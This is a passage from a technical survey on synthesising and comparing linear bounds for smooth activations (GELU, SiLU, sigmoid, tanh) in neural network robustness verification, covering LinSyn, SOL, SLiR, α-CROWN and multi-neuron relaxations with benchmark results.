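Each rule so far was derived by hand for a particular curve, by working out where it bends, when the chord is valid, and which equation gives the tangent point. A new activation requires the same work, and until someone does it, a verifier can handle the function only by decomposing it, if at all. Hand-derived rules also take a lot of code. Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of code for the single-input activations in α-CROWN, against 154 for the same functions in their own method. Since 2022, several methods have generated the bounding lines from little more than the activation's formula.

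### LinSyn: guess a line, then prove it

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, separate the guess from the proof. To find an upper line for f on [l, u], LinSyn works as follows:

1. It evaluates f at evenly spaced points in the interval.
2. Among all lines on or above these points, it finds the one with the least area underneath. The area and the constraints are linear in the slope and intercept, so a linear-programming solver can do this quickly.
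3. It estimates how far the curve rises above this line between the sample points, using a local optimiser that follows the derivative.
4. It raises the line by this estimate plus a margin of about 0.000001.
5. It passes the inequality to dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers. If dReal can't prove that the line is above the curve, LinSyn raises the line by another 0.000001 and tries again.

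Soundness depends only on step 5. dReal looks for a counterexample by enclosing the difference between the line and the curve with interval arithmetic, and it splits [l, u] into smaller pieces wherever the enclosure is too loose to decide. Once no piece can contain a counterexample, the line is proven sound. The solver works to a tolerance, here 10⁻⁷, so LinSyn must leave a tiny gap above the curve. Generating one pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

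Take sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, an example from the paper. The least-area line above these four points is 0.204x + 0.511, which passes through the middle two. Between them the curve rises above the line by up to 0.016, so the valid line is 0.204x + 0.527. At the middle of the interval it is 0.005 higher than the best possible line, and more samples would reduce this difference. (The paper prints 0.104x + 0.649 as the solution, but that line is below two of the four sample points.)

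The advantage over decomposition is larger. For SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5], Paulsen and Wang report that auto_LiRPA's decomposition gives the upper line 0.825x + 0.96 and the lower line −0.15x − 0.495. The upper line is nearly the chord, 0.822x + 0.959, but the best lower line is about 1.063x − 0.370, which is tangent to the curve at x = 1.66 and passes through the right endpoint. The area between the decomposition's lines is 23.8, four times the 5.9 between the chord and this tangent.

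On a four-layer MNIST network with SiLU, the verifier could prove 34% of images robust with decomposition and 76% with LinSyn. Running time rose from 15 to 796 seconds, mostly because of the solver calls.

### Proving the lines in advance

LinSyn repeats its proof for every neuron on every image. In a second paper from 2022, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations*, Paulsen and Wang do the proofs once per activation function, before any network is involved. They treat each interval [l, u] as the point (l, u) in the plane and divide the region where both l and u lie between −10 and 10 into square boxes with sides of 0.25. They give each box one template for the upper line, either the chord or a tangent.

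To choose between the chord and a tangent, the method samples intervals from the box and searches for points where the chord is not a valid bound. If it finds none for more than half of the intervals, it uses the chord for that box. Otherwise it uses a tangent and learns a function that maps l and u to a tangent point. To make the training examples, it fits a line by sampling and linear programming, as in LinSyn, then searches for the point where the curve has the same slope. The learned function is a linear regression or a small ReLU network, whichever has the lower error. Paulsen and Wang predict the tangent point rather than the slope because the point depends almost linearly on l and u over most of the plane.

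The lines may still cross the curve at this stage, so IbexOpt, a global optimiser based on interval arithmetic, computes an upper bound on the worst violation over all intervals in the box. The method adds this bound to every intercept. Verifying the templates takes on the order of an hour. After that, a verifier only has to round l down and u up to the grid, look up the box and evaluate its formula.

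Kern and colleagues later ran both methods on the MNIST network with SiLU. The precomputed lines took 115 seconds and proved 74 of 100 images, while LinSyn took 1,338 seconds and proved 76. (They had to replace one of LinSyn's software modules, which may have affected its time.)

The bounds are looser because one shift has to cover every interval in a box. Kern and colleagues plot cases for Mish with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. In one, the tangent fits the given interval well, but the shift for the whole box lifts it far above the curve. In another, the shift is small but the predicted tangent point is poor. The boxes in these plots are one unit wide, while those in the paper's grid are 0.25 wide, so the grid's bounds should be less loose. Intervals that extend beyond −10 or 10 have no template, so the method uses looser general bounds for them.

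### SOL: lines within a chosen distance of the optimum

LinSyn gives no limit on how far its line may be from the best one. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) gives one, starting from an exact condition for the best line. The upper hull of f on [l, u] is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the curve. An upper line is valid exactly when it is on or above this hull. Since the area depends only on a line's height at the midpoint, an upper line has the least area exactly when it meets the hull there.

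For tanh on an interval that crosses zero, the hull is straight from the left endpoint to d* and follows the curve after that. The condition then gives the least-area rule from the previous section.

To apply the condition without knowing the hull, SOL uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that f never changes by more than L times the change in x. For a smooth function, this is the largest absolute slope, which is 1.129 for GELU. SOL divides the interval into cells, evaluates f at the centre of each and finds the best line for these samples. The line's slope is also at most L in absolute value, so the gap between line and curve can shrink by at most 2Lδ within a distance δ of a centre. If the gap at the centre is at least 2Lδ, the line is valid throughout a cell that extends δ to either side.

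Where the line touches the curve, the gap between them is zero, so SOL has to raise the line. With equal cells, keeping this rise below 0.001 for GELU on [−3, 3] would take about 6,800 cells. SOL avoids this by splitting only the cells that would require too large a rise. It has a second test for functions whose slope changes at a limited rate L₂, which is 0.798 for GELU. If the line and the curve have the same slope at a cell's centre, the gap can shrink by at most ½L₂δ² within a distance δ of the centre. For the same 0.001 limit, the cell can then extend 0.05 to either side instead of 0.00044.

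The line for the samples only has to satisfy some of the constraints on a valid line, so its area is at most the optimum. The raised line is valid, so its area is at least the optimum. SOL refines the cells until the two areas differ by at most a chosen ε.

Biktairov and Deshmukh tested SOL on random intervals with GELU, SiLU and LogLog (1 − e^(−e^x)). With ε = 10⁻⁵, its lines were ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's and took a third of the time to compute. The effect on robustness proofs was small. On the MNIST network with GELU, SOL proved 73% of images robust at all three settings of ε, compared with 72% for LinSyn, and lowering ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the final output bounds by less than 1%. The lines are already so close to the least area that minimising it more exactly would gain almost nothing, so further improvement has to come from tuning them to the network's output.

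### SLiR: choose a slope, compute the intercept

LinSyn and SOL are too slow for tuning by gradient descent because each step changes the lines, which then need a new proof. On the MNIST network with GELU, Kern and colleagues measured 1,345 seconds for a single LinSyn pass over 100 images. Their own tuning method takes 40 gradient steps per image, so running it with LinSyn would take about 54,000 seconds.

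Their method, SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations, June 2026), tunes only the slope m and sets the intercept to the maximum of f(x) − mx, so the line remains a valid bound after every gradient step. The maximum is easy to compute when f′(x) = m has a closed-form solution, as it does for sigmoid, tanh and HardSwish. HardSwish is an approximation of SiLU that is quadratic between −3 and 3, where the only candidate is x = 3m − 1.5. For GELU and SiLU, the equation has no closed-form solution.

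For such functions SLiR replaces the curve with an envelope, two chains of short straight segments that provably lie above and below it. It builds the envelope once, before tuning starts, over a range wide enough for all neurons in a layer:

1. Starting from the left end, it makes each segment as long as possible while keeping the chord within about 0.0001 of the curve. This step uses ordinary numerical routines and proves nothing.
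2. For a segment with slope γ, it computes a proven upper limit on f(x) − γx over the segment. This limit becomes the intercept of the upper segment. A proven lower limit gives the lower segment.
3. During tuning, it finds the intercept for a slope m from the upper chain instead of f. On each segment the difference between the chain and mx is linear, so its maximum is at the right end if γ is larger than m and at the left end otherwise.

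Each segment has its own shift, so neighbouring segments may not meet, but they all still lie above the curve. For GELU, the segments are about 0.032 long near zero, where the curve bends most, and roughly 90 of them cover [−3, 3]. The intercept is at most about 0.0002 too high. The number of proofs depends on the number of segments, so a layer with thousands of neurons needs no more proofs than a small layer with the same range.

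### The proof behind the envelope

Only step 2 of SLiR requires proving something about the curve itself. This step uses Piyavskii's 1972 method, which needs only function values and a Lipschitz constant.

Suppose we want a lower limit for GELU on [−2, 0], where its slope never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. GELU is −0.0455 at the left end and 0 at the right end. From either end inwards, it can fall by at most 0.5 per unit. Lines falling at this rate from the two ends meet at x ≈ −1.045, at a height of −0.523, so GELU can't go below −0.523 on the interval. The method then evaluates GELU at the meeting point, where it is −0.155, and repeats the construction on both parts, which raises the limit to −0.339. It keeps splitting the part with the lowest limit, bringing the overall limit closer to the true minimum of −0.170. If it stops early, the limit is looser but still sound. SLiR starts from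 100 points and stops when the limit is within 0.0001 of the function, or after 1,000 rounds.

Kern and colleagues make two changes that give tighter limits from the same number of evaluations. First, a user can supply different Lipschitz constants for different stretches. For example, GELU's slope never exceeds 0.129 in absolute value to the left of its minimum. Second, they use the fact that the function to bound is always f(x) − γx. The textbook constant for this difference is L + |γ|, but f's slope lies between −L and L, so the slope of the difference lies between −L − γ and L − γ. For GELU and a segment with slope 1, the difference can therefore rise by at most 0.129 per unit, while the textbook constant would allow 2.129.

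### Why some slopes are never worth using

For many slopes, another valid line is at least as tight across the whole interval. On [−1, 1], the upper line for GELU with slope 0.3 is 0.3x + 0.5413. It meets the chord, 0.5x + 0.3413, at x = 1 and is above it everywhere else in the interval, so the chord dominates it.

The same happens for every slope outside the range of the upper hull's slopes. Let a_max be the hull's steepest slope, which occurs at its left end. The lowest valid line with a slope larger than a_max touches the hull only at l. The line through the same point with slope a_max also lies on or above the hull, because the hull's slope never exceeds a_max, and it is lower everywhere to the right of l. The same argument applies at the right end to slopes below a_min, the hull's smallest slope. SLiR can therefore restrict the upper slope to [a_min, a_max], and the lower slope to the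 corresponding range for the lower hull, without excluding any useful line.

These ranges agree with those found by hand for tanh and GELU in earlier sections. Where the upper hull is the chord, as it is for GELU on any interval containing zero, the upper line can have only one slope.

SLiR estimates both hulls from sampled points and updates them at every gradient step, since the intervals may shrink. An error in this estimate can't make a line invalid because the intercept rule still applies. To keep the slope inside its range, SLiR tunes an unrestricted number θ and sets

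slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ).

A fixed step size then works for both wide ranges and narrow ones, such as 0.057 to 0.125 in one LogLog example. When Kern and colleagues tuned the slopes directly and without limits, the output bounds became much worse after the first step.

The starting value of θ has to reproduce the starting slope. If that slope is a fraction p of the way through its range, the correct value is ln(p / (1 − p)). The printed formula omits the factor 1 − p, so an implementation that copied it would, for example, start one third of the way through the range when it should start halfway.

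### Results on trained networks

Kern and colleagues tested one convolutional network per activation and dataset, each on 100 images. Every pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. They built SLiR into auto_LiRPA, so it shares its back-substitution code with α-CROWN, and ran every method on four processor cores. The column "At most" gives the number of correctly classified images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could prove more. Pairs of numbers are the counts before and after tuning. AtanSq is arctan(x)² − x.

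| Network | At most | Example-guided | LinSyn | SOL | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 64, 70 | 72, 75 |
| MNIST, SiLU | 86 | 74 | 76 | 76 | 34, 47 | 76, 76 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | 28 | – | – | 0, 6 | 63, 66 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | 11 | – | – | 0, 9 | 81, 86 |
| MNIST, LogLog | 85 | – | 23 | 24 | failed | 23, 32 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | 88 | 16 | – | – | 1, 3 | 18, 25 |
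| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 11, 14 | 20, 21 |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 61 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 2, 5 | 23, 23 |

The SOL counts come from the SOL paper. The abstract claims up to 7.8 times more verified properties, which matches the LiSHT row, where SLiR verified 86 images and the best competitor verified 11.

SLiR's tuning helped less with GELU and SiLU. It added three proofs for GELU on the MNIST network, one for GELU on the CIFAR-10 network and none for SiLU on either dataset. Ten images remain undecided on the MNIST network with SiLU, and 39 on the CIFAR-10 network with GELU. Kern and colleagues suggest that tuning helps less on CIFAR-10 because the pre-activation intervals are narrower there, which leaves less choice of slope.

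α-CROWN is often faster than SLiR, especially before tuning, because it takes its starting lines from formulas, while SLiR has to build envelopes and search for slopes.

| Total seconds for 100 images | α-CROWN, before and after tuning | SLiR, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 6.7, 3,488 | 647, 5,794 |
| MNIST, SiLU | 9.8, 3,959 | 567, 5,860 |
| MNIST, Mish | 45.2, 16,172 | 857, 6,213 |
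| CIFAR-10, GELU | 13.6, 19,465 | 466, 17,880 |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 14.5, 16,339 | 434, 18,372 |

Still, SLiR verified 72 images with GELU in 647 seconds without tuning its lines, while α-CROWN verified 70 after 3,488 seconds of tuning. A user verifying many GELU networks could reasonably skip the tuning.

Removing parts of SLiR one at a time made little difference for GELU and SiLU. On the MNIST networks, every reduced version proved 74 images with GELU after tuning and 76 or 77 with SiLU. Removing the restriction to the hull's slopes mattered more for LiSHT, where the count fell from 86 to 79, and for LogLog, where it fell from 32 to 25. For GELU, this change lowered the count by one and cut the time from 5,095 to 3,389 seconds, because the program no longer had to compute hulls.

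On the fully connected sigmoid and tanh networks from the previous section, which come from the ERAN benchmark collection, tuned SLiR proved 33 and 21 images with exact critical points, almost matching α-CROWN. With the envelope instead, it proved 31 and 21, and the tuning run for tanh took 11,364 seconds rather than 4,953 because a wide range of inputs needs many segments. A third network of the same size uses ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 otherwise. α-CROWN doesn't support ELU, but SLiR proved 62 images before tuning and 64 after.

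### Better starting lines

SLiR's lead over α-CROWN on tanh and GELU was larger before tuning than after. SLiR chooses its initial lines by running 100 gradient steps to find slopes that leave a small area between them, while α-CROWN uses hand-designed rules for these functions.

In an appendix, Kern and colleagues plot some intervals on which the rules give loose bounds. In the tanh example, the area between the lines is 7.48 for α-CROWN and 4.54 for SLiR. They show similar cases for GELU. They don't explain the tanh case, but a line through the endpoint can be much looser than the midpoint tangent on a lopsided interval, as the comparison on [−1, 4] showed. The plots show selected failures, so they don't indicate how much is lost on a typical neuron. The proof counts before tuning are better evidence that the starting lines matter.

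### How much of the SiLU gap comes from decomposition

α-CROWN's counts for SiLU fit a verifier that decomposes the function, but a loose hand-made rule could have produced them too. The older measurements make decomposition much more likely. When Paulsen and Wang tested auto_LiRPA in 2022, it decomposed both functions and proved 34% of the MNIST images with SiLU and 1% with GELU. In the 2026 comparison, which used networks from the same benchmark, α-CROWN's untuned lines proved 34 images with SiLU and 64 with GELU. The GELU result improved greatly after the library gained a rule for that function, and the SiLU result stayed where it was.

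The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. For SiLU, the result was 3% of the correctly classified images in 2022 and 2 images out of 100 in 2026. For GELU, the count rose from none to 11. The 2022 test used the tanh approximation of GELU, which breaks into more operations than x·Φ(x), so some of GELU's improvement may come from the change of formula.

Decomposing SiLU probably accounts for nearly all of the 42-image difference between α-CROWN and SLiR on the MNIST network before tuning. LinSyn and SOL also reached 76 with fixed lines, and the precomputed templates reached 74. These methods find their lines in different ways, but all of them bound SiLU as one curve. Tuning then raised α-CROWN's count by 13 images, leaving it 29 behind. This is consistent with the earlier calculation on [−1, 1], where no choice of weights for the multiplication planes could raise the lower line to the curve at zero.

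The LSTM results in the *LinSyn* paper support this explanation. An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid of one quantity by a tanh of another, so treating the two factors as unrelated loses much less. Decomposition proved 93% of the test sentences and LinSyn proved 91%.

The GELU results give a better estimate of what SLiR adds to a verifier that already has a hand-made rule. On one MNIST network, it added eight verified images before tuning and five after. α-CROWN would probably come similarly close to SLiR on SiLU if it had a rule like the one Shi and colleagues derived for GELU, but Kern and colleagues didn't test one.

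## How tight the bounds are compared with those for ReLU

Linear bounds lose some precision on every interval for the smooth activations, but for ReLU they do so only when zero, where ReLU has its corner, is inside the interval. On intervals around zero, the loss is often smaller for the smooth activations than for ReLU.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A ReLU is stable if its pre-activation interval doesn't contain both negative and positive numbers. It then returns either its input z or 0 on the whole interval, so its upper and lower lines coincide. Luna, by LeCates and Wu, therefore gives stable ReLUs a fixed slope of 1 or 0 and stores tunable slopes only for the unstable ones.

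For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the chord, u(z − l)/(u − l), and there are two lower lines, 0 and z. Together they bound the triangle relaxation, which has its corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The side on the horizontal axis has length |l| and the opposite corner has height u, so

area of the triangle = |l|·u/2.

Bound propagation can keep only one lower line, αz with α between 0 and 1. At the midpoint of the interval the chord has height u/2 and the lower line has height α(l + u)/2. Multiplying the gap there by the width gives

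area with two lines = (u − l)·(u − α(l + u))/2.

The best choice is α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if it is smaller. The area is then (u − l)/2 times the smaller of |l| and u, and dividing by the triangle's area gives

ratio = 1 + (smaller of |l| and u)/(larger of |l| and u).

On [−r, r], the two lines enclose an area of r² whatever α is, which is twice the triangle's area of r²/2. The loss is much smaller on a lopsided interval such as [−0.1, 1], where the lines enclose an area of 0.055 and the triangle has an area of 0.050.

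A relaxation with twice the area can give an equally tight bound on the output. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x. The lower lines 0 and x each give y ≥ −0.5 when used alone. The triangle uses both, so y is at least the larger of −0.5x and 0.5x, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. The single lower line 0.5x also gives y ≥ 0. A verifier that uses one lower line and tunes its slope α can therefore match the triangle's bound, at least for this output.

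### Two lines, the hull and joint constraints

A verifier can describe a layer of activations at three levels of precision:

- **Two lines per neuron.** Back-substitution needs this form.
- **The convex hull of each graph.** This is the region between the upper hull and the lower hull, the largest convex function that is nowhere above the graph. For an unstable ReLU it is the triangle.
- **Joint constraints over several neurons.** These exclude combinations of activation values that are possible for each neuron separately but not for all of them at once.

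The hull of a smooth activation has a partly curved boundary. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows the hull of tanh on an interval that crosses zero, bounded by two straight segments and parts of the tanh curve. For GELU on [−1, 1], the upper boundary is the chord and the lower boundary is the curve.

No finite set of lines can exactly reproduce a curved boundary. Two tangents to a strictly convex curve meet below it, leaving a gap between them and the curve. Adding a third tangent between their points of contact removes most of that gap and leaves two smaller ones. For GELU on [−1, 1], the chord and the single tangent 0.5x enclose an area of 0.683. Adding tangents at −0.7 and 0.7 reduces this to 0.463, and infinitely many tangents would reduce it to 0.441, the area of the convex hull.

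A solver that accepts curved constraints can use the hull directly. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, derive the hull's lower and upper boundaries for sigmoid-type functions, SiLU and GELU, for use in global optimisation.

For a single output, however, one well-chosen line per side can be as good as the hull, as in the ReLU example. In a network with one hidden layer, the output bound for fixed lines is the minimum of a linear function over the input box. For a fixed input, the best valid lower line reaches the height of the lower hull. By the minimax theorem, minimising over inputs and choosing the best lines can be done in either order, because the valid lines form a convex set and the expression is linear in the lines and in the input separately. The best bound from tuned lines therefore equals the bound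 from the hull. Salman and colleagues extend this to deeper networks with fixed intervals by proving that the best bound from the hulls equals the best value of a dual optimisation problem, whose variables act as the slopes of the lines.

The area between the two lines measures how tight a verifier's bounds are when the lines are fixed rather than tuned to a particular output. The area of the convex hull is a better guide to how tight they can be after tuning.

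### ReLU, GELU and SiLU around zero

Like GELU and SiLU, ReLU has the form x·g(x), with a step from 0 to 1 as its factor g. On [−r, r], the chord of each function has slope ½, and x/2 is a valid lower line that touches the graph at the midpoint. The two lines are parallel, and the formula for the chord's height at zero gives the gap between them:

gap = r·(g(r) − g(−r))/2.

| | Gap on [−r, r] | Gap as a share of ReLU's |
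|---|---|---|
| ReLU | r/2 | 1 |
| GELU | (2Φ(r) − 1)·r/2 | 2Φ(r) − 1 |
| SiLU | tanh(r/2)·r/2 | tanh(r/2) |

Both shares are below 1, so the two-line bounds for GELU and SiLU are tighter than those for ReLU on every interval centred on zero. GELU's share is the probability that a standard normal variable is between −r and r, which is 68% for r = 1, 95% for r = 2 and 99.7% for r = 3. SiLU's share grows more slowly and is 46%, 76% and 91% for the same values of r.

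The relative difference is largest on narrow intervals, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval, while ReLU still has its corner at zero. On [−0.1, 0.1], the gap is 0.05 for ReLU, 0.0040 for GELU and 0.0025 for SiLU.

The hulls give a different result, as the areas in this table show.

| Interval | ReLU, two lines | ReLU, triangle | GELU, two lines | GELU, hull | SiLU, two lines | SiLU, hull |
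|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.441 | 0.462 | 0.303 |
| [−2, 2] | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.82 | 2.28 | 3.05 | 1.92 |
| [−4, 4] | 16.0 | 8.00 | 16.0 | 8.74 | 15.4 | 8.92 |

GELU's hull is smaller than ReLU's triangle only up to r ≈ 1.25, and SiLU's only up to r ≈ 2.2. On wider intervals, the chords of all three functions are at nearly the same height, but the smooth curves run below ReLU near zero, so their hulls extend further down. This difference doesn't show up in the two-line relaxation because ReLU's single lower line already cuts below the corner. For a verifier that tunes its lines, wide intervals may therefore be slightly harder with GELU than with ReLU.

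The advantage with two lines also depends on the interval being roughly centred on zero. On [−3, 1], the least area is 2.00 for ReLU, 2.25 for SiLU and 2.31 for GELU. The next table again gives areas for the best two lines, but keeps u at 1 and moves l towards it, as happens when a verifier finds a better lower limit for a neuron.

| Interval | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.462 |
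| [−0.5, 1] | 0.375 | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| [−0.1, 1] | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0.075 | 0.054 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

ReLU's bounds are the tightest of the three by l = −0.1. At l = 0, ReLU becomes stable and its error is zero.

### Intervals away from zero

Smooth activations have no such point at which the error vanishes. To estimate what remains, approximate f near the midpoint c of a short interval by a parabola with the same slope and curvature. Write w for the width u − l. The parabola's endpoints lie a distance of |f″(c)|·(w/2)²/2 from the tangent at c, both on the same side, and the chord joins them. The chord is therefore parallel to the tangent, and

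gap ≈ |f″(c)|·(u − l)²/8.

The area is this gap multiplied by the width. Halving an interval therefore divides the gap by about four and the area by about eight. The formula is exact where the function is a parabola, as HardSwish is between −3 and 3. Elsewhere it is most accurate when the curvature is nearly constant. For sigmoid on [0, 2], it gives 0.045, and the true gap is 0.041.

On [2, 4], the ReLU relaxation is exact. GELU is concave there, so its chord is a lower bound and its tangent at the midpoint, x = 3, is an upper bound. At x = 3 the chord has height 2.977 and the tangent has height 2.996, so the gap is 0.019 and the area between the lines is 0.038. SiLU changes from convex to concave at 2.399, inside the interval, but its chord is still a valid lower bound and its midpoint tangent is a valid upper bound. The gap at x = 3 is 0.013 for SiLU, 0.021 for sigmoid and 0.013 for tanh.

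These gaps are small, but they add up across neurons. Suppose 500 GELU neurons, each with the interval [2, 4], feed into one output with weights of the same size. At the midpoint of each interval, the gap between the output's upper and lower linear bounds is about as large as the gap from 19 unstable ReLUs on [−1, 1] with weights of that size. If all 500 neurons were ReLUs on [2, 4], the gap would be zero.

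Further from zero, GELU becomes almost straight sooner than SiLU. On [4, 6], GELU's gap is about 0.00006 and SiLU's is 0.010. GELU's curvature shrinks with the normal distribution's tail, which decays much faster than the sigmoid's. Treating a GELU neuron as exactly linear on such an interval would still be unsound, but correct linear bounds add negligible looseness.

### Wide intervals for sigmoid and tanh

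Because sigmoid and tanh have bounded outputs, two constant lines at the output limits keep the gap below 1 for sigmoid and below 2 for tanh on any interval. On [−10, 10], CROWN's lines have gaps of 0.48 for sigmoid and 1.31 for tanh, while the gap for ReLU is 5.

These numbers make the relaxations of the bounded functions look tighter than they are. If an output varies by at most 1, even a small gap can be large relative to that variation, and the next layer can compensate for the small range with larger weights, which also scale up the gap. Dividing the gap by the activation's exact output range on the interval gives a fairer comparison.

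| Gap as a share of the output range | [−1, 1] | [−4, 4] | [−10, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GELU | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| SiLU | 23% | 46% | 49% |
| Sigmoid | 2% | 21% | 48% |
| Tanh | 7% | 41% | 66% |

Sigmoid and tanh are nearly straight around zero, so on narrow intervals there their relaxations are far tighter than those of GELU, SiLU and ReLU. As the interval widens, the shares for sigmoid and tanh approach 100%. Over most of the interval, the upper line is then close to the top of the output range and the lower line close to the bottom, so the lines give little information about how the output depends on the input. ReLU's share stays at 50% on every interval centred on zero.

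Wide intervals matter more in deep networks, because each layer's relaxation error widens the intervals of the next. With sigmoid or tanh, wider intervals also increase the relative error. This may explain the low proof counts on the six-layer tanh network in the experiments by Kern and colleagues, although they didn't report the interval widths needed to test this.

### The convex relaxation barrier

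Replacing two fixed lines with the hull makes each neuron's relaxation as tight as possible on its own interval. Salman and colleagues studied how much this helps in practice. Their framework covers every method, including CROWN and DeepPoly, that relaxes one layer at a time using proven limits for each pre-activation. They proved that no such method can give a better bound than the hulls, whether the activation is sigmoid, tanh or ReLU. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

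The experiments measured the barrier only on ReLU networks, for which the hull is the triangle and a linear-programming solver can find the exact optimum. The solver also has to run twice for every hidden neuron to compute that neuron's best limits. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table gives results for one architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on MNIST. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some permitted change to the pixels. The second column shows the share for which an attack or an exact solver found such a change. The remaining columns show upper bounds on the robust error, calculated as the share of images that each method failed to prove robust.

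| Training and pixel change | Found | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Triangles everywhere | Two fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable bounds, 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the triangle relaxation lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points. The true error is at most 34.4%, so the bound is still at least 27 points too high. Both relaxations give bounds close to the true error only for the network trained to have good relaxation bounds.

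A second experiment measured the largest provable perturbation radius on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, this radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that an attack found. An attack can miss smaller perturbations, so part of this gap may come from the attack rather than the relaxation. The first experiment doesn't have this problem because it includes an exact solver.

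The size of the barrier for GELU or SiLU networks is unknown. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues describe how even the best relaxation in their framework loses precision. It relaxes each layer over a box, as if the layer's pre-activations could take any combination of values within their limits. It also computes these limits recursively, so a loose limit in one layer loosens all later ones. Neither loss depends on the shape of the activation, so both also occur in GELU and SiLU networks.

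### Looking at the inputs behind a neuron

A relaxation of a single neuron can still pass the barrier if it accounts for how the inputs determine z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this for ReLU by treating the activation and the preceding affine step as a single function of several inputs. Its fast propagation method gave better results on networks from the ERAN collection than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

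A small example shows where the gain comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1] and let a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The pre-activation interval is [−1, 1], so the chord gives

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the chord permits a = 0.5, although the ReLU returns 0. The constraint a ≤ x₂ always holds, because x₁ ≤ 1 implies x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ x₂, and x₂ is not negative. By the same argument, a ≤ x₁. The largest possible value of a − x₂ is 0.5 with the chord, but the constraint a ≤ x₂ lowers it to 0, which is the true maximum.

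The chord is the tightest linear upper bound that depends on z alone, but many different inputs can produce z = 0, and the chord gives them all the same upper bound.

GELU benefits in the same way. It is convex on [−1, 1], so its output is a convex function of x₁ and x₂, and any linear function that is at least as large as this output at the four corners of the input square is an upper bound on the whole square. Such a bound can be exact at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z = 0, whereas the chord is 0.341 too high there.

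### Joint constraints over several neurons

Relaxing several neurons together can give larger gains. *PRIMA* (2021) points out that relaxing each neuron separately permits every combination of points from the individual hulls. The resulting region is larger than the layer's joint hull by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

In the DeepPoly example from the first section, two ReLUs receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The chords bound the sum of the outputs by 3, while the true maximum is 2. Using triangles gives the same bound because they have the same upper lines.

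Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], but they can't both be 2. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which covers half of the square that the two intervals describe. The sum of two ReLUs is a convex function, so an upper bound that holds at the four corners holds on the whole diamond. One such bound is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

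This joint constraint gives the exact maximum. For two GELUs, the chords give x₁ + 1.909 ≤ 2.909. GELU isn't convex on all of [−2, 2], but it lies below the convex two-segment path used to prove its chord valid. Checking that path at the four corners gives a joint bound of x₁ + 0.954 ≤ 1.954, which is also exact. The gain of about 1 is nearly the same for both activations because it comes from the shape of the diamond. On a layer like this one, adding joint constraints changes the bound much more than switching between GELU and ReLU does.

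Computing such constraints takes a lot of computation. An earlier method for groups of k ReLUs solved an exact convex-hull problem in 2k dimensions for every group, which limited the number and size of the groups. *PRIMA* breaks the problem into lower-dimensional parts and approximates the hull. It supports tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU.

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) avoids computing the exact hull for ReLU. It uses ReLU's own linear pieces as the lower faces of an enclosing region and builds the upper faces next to them. Smooth activations have no linear pieces to reuse, so *WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) first encloses the activation using functions made of two linear pieces, then bounds the joint region of these simpler functions. The method covers sigmoid, tanh and GELU, among others.

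WraAct constructs its regions about 400 times faster on average than SBLM+PDDM, an earlier method for general activations, and uses half as many constraints. It handles groups with up to eight input dimensions in less than ten seconds. In a test on 100 samples, it verified more than 40, compared with fewer than 10 for single-neuron relaxations, and it verified up to 20 more than *PRIMA*. However, the single-neuron baseline was very weak. Joint constraints can add fewer verified samples on a network where single-neuron relaxations already verify most of them.

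Back-substitution with one line per side can't use these joint constraints directly, because each involves several activations. Kern and colleagues also note that WraAct does not support tuning the slopes. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) lifts existing single-neuron relaxations into more precise multi-neuron ones.

### What trained networks can show

The areas describe single neurons. Testing whether smooth activations make whole networks easier or harder to verify would require training the same architecture with ReLU and with GELU and running the same verifier on both. The published measurements are close to this but don't include ReLU.

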